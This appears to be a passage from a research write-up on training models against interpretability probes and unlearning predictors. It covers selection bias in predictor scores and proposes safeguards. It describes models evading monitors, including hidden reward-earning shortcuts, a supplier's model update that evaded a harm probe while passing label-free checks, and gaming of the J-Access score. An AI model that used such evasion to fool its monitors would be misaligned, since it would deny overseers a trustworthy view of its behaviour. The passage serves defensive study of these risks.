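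Refitting may not be enough if something else rewards the bad behaviour. In Google's run, shortcuts presumably still earned reward on the task, so a model could do well by taking them without mentioning them. In the probe study, nothing rewarded harmful or dishonest answers, and the model lost little by changing them. The term that kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions also limited how far its activations could drift.

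The amount of training also matters. At 16 prompts per step, the harmfulness runs used 800 prompts over 50 steps and the honesty runs used 480 over 30, far fewer than a typical reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's result with reasoning monitors suggests that evasion may appear only under stronger optimisation, and the probe study does not establish what happens in that case.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Song and colleagues asked whether suppressed knowledge would return after retraining, which is a harder test than whether a model currently gives harmful answers. The probe study did check that its improvements survived an attempt to delete the refusal direction. The attempt changed StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07 for models trained against refitted probes, but raised the standard Llama-3 model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The researchers also tried two kinds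 of adversarial prompt but did not adapt them to the probe training.

A more direct comparison would be to train a model against refitted probes for thousands of steps on a task where the bad behaviour is rewarded. If the behaviour still improved, the case for using probes in training would be much stronger. For now, a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal. The single linear probe and the set of non-linear probes detected harmful text about equally well in the original models, but training against the non-linear set reduced harmful answers more.

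### Choosing the best-scoring candidate

Selection doesn't change any of the candidates, so it can't teach a model to hide anything. It still makes the winner's score look better than it should. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of an unlearned model and releases the one with the best predictor score. If the score $x$ and the true outcome $y$ are both normal, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$, then

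$$y = r x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$$

where $e$ is independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.6, the expected outcome for that candidate is 0.6 × 2.5, or only 1.5 standard deviations above average.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates. It also includes a correlation of 0.18, which J-Access achieved among models that pass the ordinary forgetting test. All figures are standard deviations above average, and a higher score means a better forecast.

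| Candidates | Score of the winner | Expected outcome, correlation 0.6 | Expected outcome, correlation 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Selection still helps here, because the expected outcome of 1.5 is much better than the 0 expected from a random choice. But the expected outcome is lower than the score, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. At a correlation of 0.6, the gap is 0.6 with ten candidates and 1.3 with a thousand.

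The developer can do much better by using the predictor to make a shortlist. If the developer measures the real outcome for the ten best scorers out of 100 and releases the one with the best outcome, the expected outcome is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, assuming the outcome measurements are accurate. Measuring all 100 would give 2.5, so ten full evaluations capture most of the benefit. Running the predictor again on the winner is less useful, because it would correct for random error in the score but not for real differences between the score and the outcome.

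These calculations assume that score and outcome are related in the same way for all candidates. If one of the 100 has a score of 3 for reasons unrelated to the outcome, perhaps because its training included a penalty on the predictor, it will have the highest score about 87% of the time. If its true outcome is average, the expected outcome of the selected candidate falls from 1.5 to about 0.25. A developer who selects on a predictor should therefore make sure that no candidate was trained against it.

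For each run in the probe study, the researchers picked the training step with the lowest harmfulness score on 100 prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the model's original general ability. They then tested that version on 40 different prompts, so luck on the first set couldn't inflate the result on the second.

### Deliberate manipulation

People can train models to evade monitors. In three of five runs by Shire and Kim, a supplier who controlled a model update reduced a probe's detection of one of three targeted kinds of harm without triggering either of two checks that don't use labels. A check that used labelled harmful prompts flagged every such case.

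The result counts against Shire and Kim's prediction that no single attacker would get past both label-free checks. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the 95% interval extends from about 15% to 95%. Shire and Kim added the labelled check after they had the other results, and it still needs to be tested against new attacks, including attacks by a supplier who knows that the developer uses it.

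### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to keep at least one predictor out of training. The accidents at Google and Anthropic show that deciding not to train on a signal isn't enough, because a grader may still have access to it. Developers therefore have to check what information each part of the reward uses. Developers who want to train against probes can refit the probes during training and hold back a different kind of measurement, such as J-Access or, for an unlearned model, the depth score. A fresh probe trained on the same examples is a weaker check, since it gave the same reading whether or not the behaviour had improved.

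An independent causal check can show that an improvement in the score isn't real. In Song and colleagues' experiment, J-Access improved while the depth score stayed flat, which should have made a developer suspicious. For a probe or steering vector, the developer can run a causal check by deleting the direction and seeing whether behaviour changes. A causal check isn't enough to certify the model, because the depth score didn't reflect the rise in recovery. Song and colleagues also did not train against the depth score, so it may be just as easy to game as J-Access.

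A labelled holdout, a set of examples kept out of training and selection, measures the outcome directly. For a probe, it should cover each kind of harm separately. In a holdout with equal numbers of three kinds, a fall in detection of one kind from 80% to 60% lowers the overall rate by only about seven points. Testing 80 prompts of the affected kind before the update and another 80 after it gives the developer roughly a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant drop. For unlearning, the equivalent is a relearning test scored on facts left out of the retraining. Whenever a developer changes the model in response to a holdout result, that holdout becomes part of the selection, so some labelled examples should stay unused until the final decision.
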